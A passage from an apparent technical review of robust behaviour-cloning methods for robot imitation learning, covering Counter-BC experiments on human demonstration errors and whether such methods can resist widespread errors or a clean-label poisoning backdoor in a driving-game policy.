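The sum covers a sample of actions a′ within Δ of a, and π̃ is the policy's probabilities for those actions, rescaled to add up to one. The penalty is low when the policy puts most of its probability on one action within that range, and high when it spreads its probability over many actions or puts most of it on one outside the range. When Δ is zero, the method is ordinary cloning.

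The penalty does not identify the intended action. In the example, any constant output between 0.15 and 0.3 would do equally well. Sagheb and Losey rely on the fact that neural networks tend to give similar outputs in similar states, which favours simple policies. If Δ is too large, the policy becomes simpler than the task requires and can do worse than plain cloning. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5, with actions scaled to a maximum length of 1, and larger values for less skilled teachers.

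Counter-BC was tested on real human errors, unlike Liu and colleagues' method. Twenty students practised for a few minutes, then each played air hockey for two minutes by steering a robot arm with a joystick. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Policies were then trained on samples of 200 to 3,200 state-action pairs from the combined recordings, with 50 training runs per method. Policies trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained by plain cloning, by Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting, or by a method that estimates how reliable the demonstrations are in each state.

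Sagheb and Losey also tested Counter-BC with the 300 demonstrations by six operators in robomimic's Can task. Its success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than plain cloning's, and 15% higher than that of cloning with memory. In their simulations, reweighting sometimes did better than Counter-BC when the demonstrator usually acted perfectly but occasionally made a random error. This makes sense because an occasional large error can fall well outside Δ, while the most common action is still right.

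This is the best evidence from these methods that robust training helps with human error, but it has limits. The students were beginners, the policies were small networks, and the air hockey robot received the positions of the puck and paddle instead of images. Training took about five times as long as plain cloning. Counter-BC also tends to settle on one technique when several are right, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. If the teachers have different goals, it would probably learn only one of them.

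### Which kinds of corruption can these methods handle?

Scattered slips are the easiest corruption to tolerate, because correct records outnumber wrong ones in nearly every situation. A slip spoils a run of neighbouring rows, but random batches separate those rows. Robust training may help little, however, since definite errors covered only about 0.06% of frames in the expert parcel-handling recordings described earlier. It could even do harm if it neglects recoveries, which can be as rare as the slips.

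Recordings that are bad throughout are harder to tolerate. Suppose 5 of 50 recordings come from an operator who did the task badly. A robust method can still learn the right action at the start of the task, because the other 45 recordings outnumber the bad ones there. But a bad recording may soon include states that no good recording contains, such as a mug lying on its side. All the records of those states are then bad, and no method that relies on a majority can correct them. This does little damage if the trained policy never reaches those states.

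None of these methods can be relied on to correct an error that most demonstrators share. In the earlier example of the mug and the hidden rim, 60 of the 100 records of one hard situation were wrong, but those 60 made up only 0.6% of the dataset. At that rate, robust behaviour cloning allows batches of up to 55 pairs, and about 42% of batches that size would contain a pair from the hard situation. Because that is fewer than half, the median gap between a policy that releases the mug at the right height and one that copies the error is zero. Reweighting would make the wrong height more likely, and under Counter-BC it would count as a consistent explanation of the data. The same problem arises when the camera clock is late in every recording, because no correctly timed records exist to outnumber the bad ones.

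Another weakness is that the guarantee does not rule out a backdoor planted by clean-label poisoning. In the driving game with the red square, the attacker marked 2.31% of the frames and left every action correct. The formal definition of corruption covers this attack because it includes changes to states as well as actions. But the guarantee measures error only in states that the expert visits, and none of those contain the square. A policy with a working backdoor could therefore match the expert perfectly by that measure.

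Robust behaviour cloning might weaken such a backdoor. With 2.31% of the pairs marked, it allows batches of up to 14 pairs, and only about 28% of batches that size would contain a marked frame. Learning to rely on the square would therefore not improve the median gap, although it does reduce the penalty in plain cloning. Reweighting would probably strengthen the backdoor, because the cloned policy chose to accelerate in 96% of images with the square, and the marked frames would therefore keep nearly their full weight in the next round.

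Liu and colleagues altered only actions, so their experiments cannot show whether robust behaviour cloning weakens a backdoor. Testing this on the poisoned driving-game recordings would take little compute, because the game and its policy are both small.
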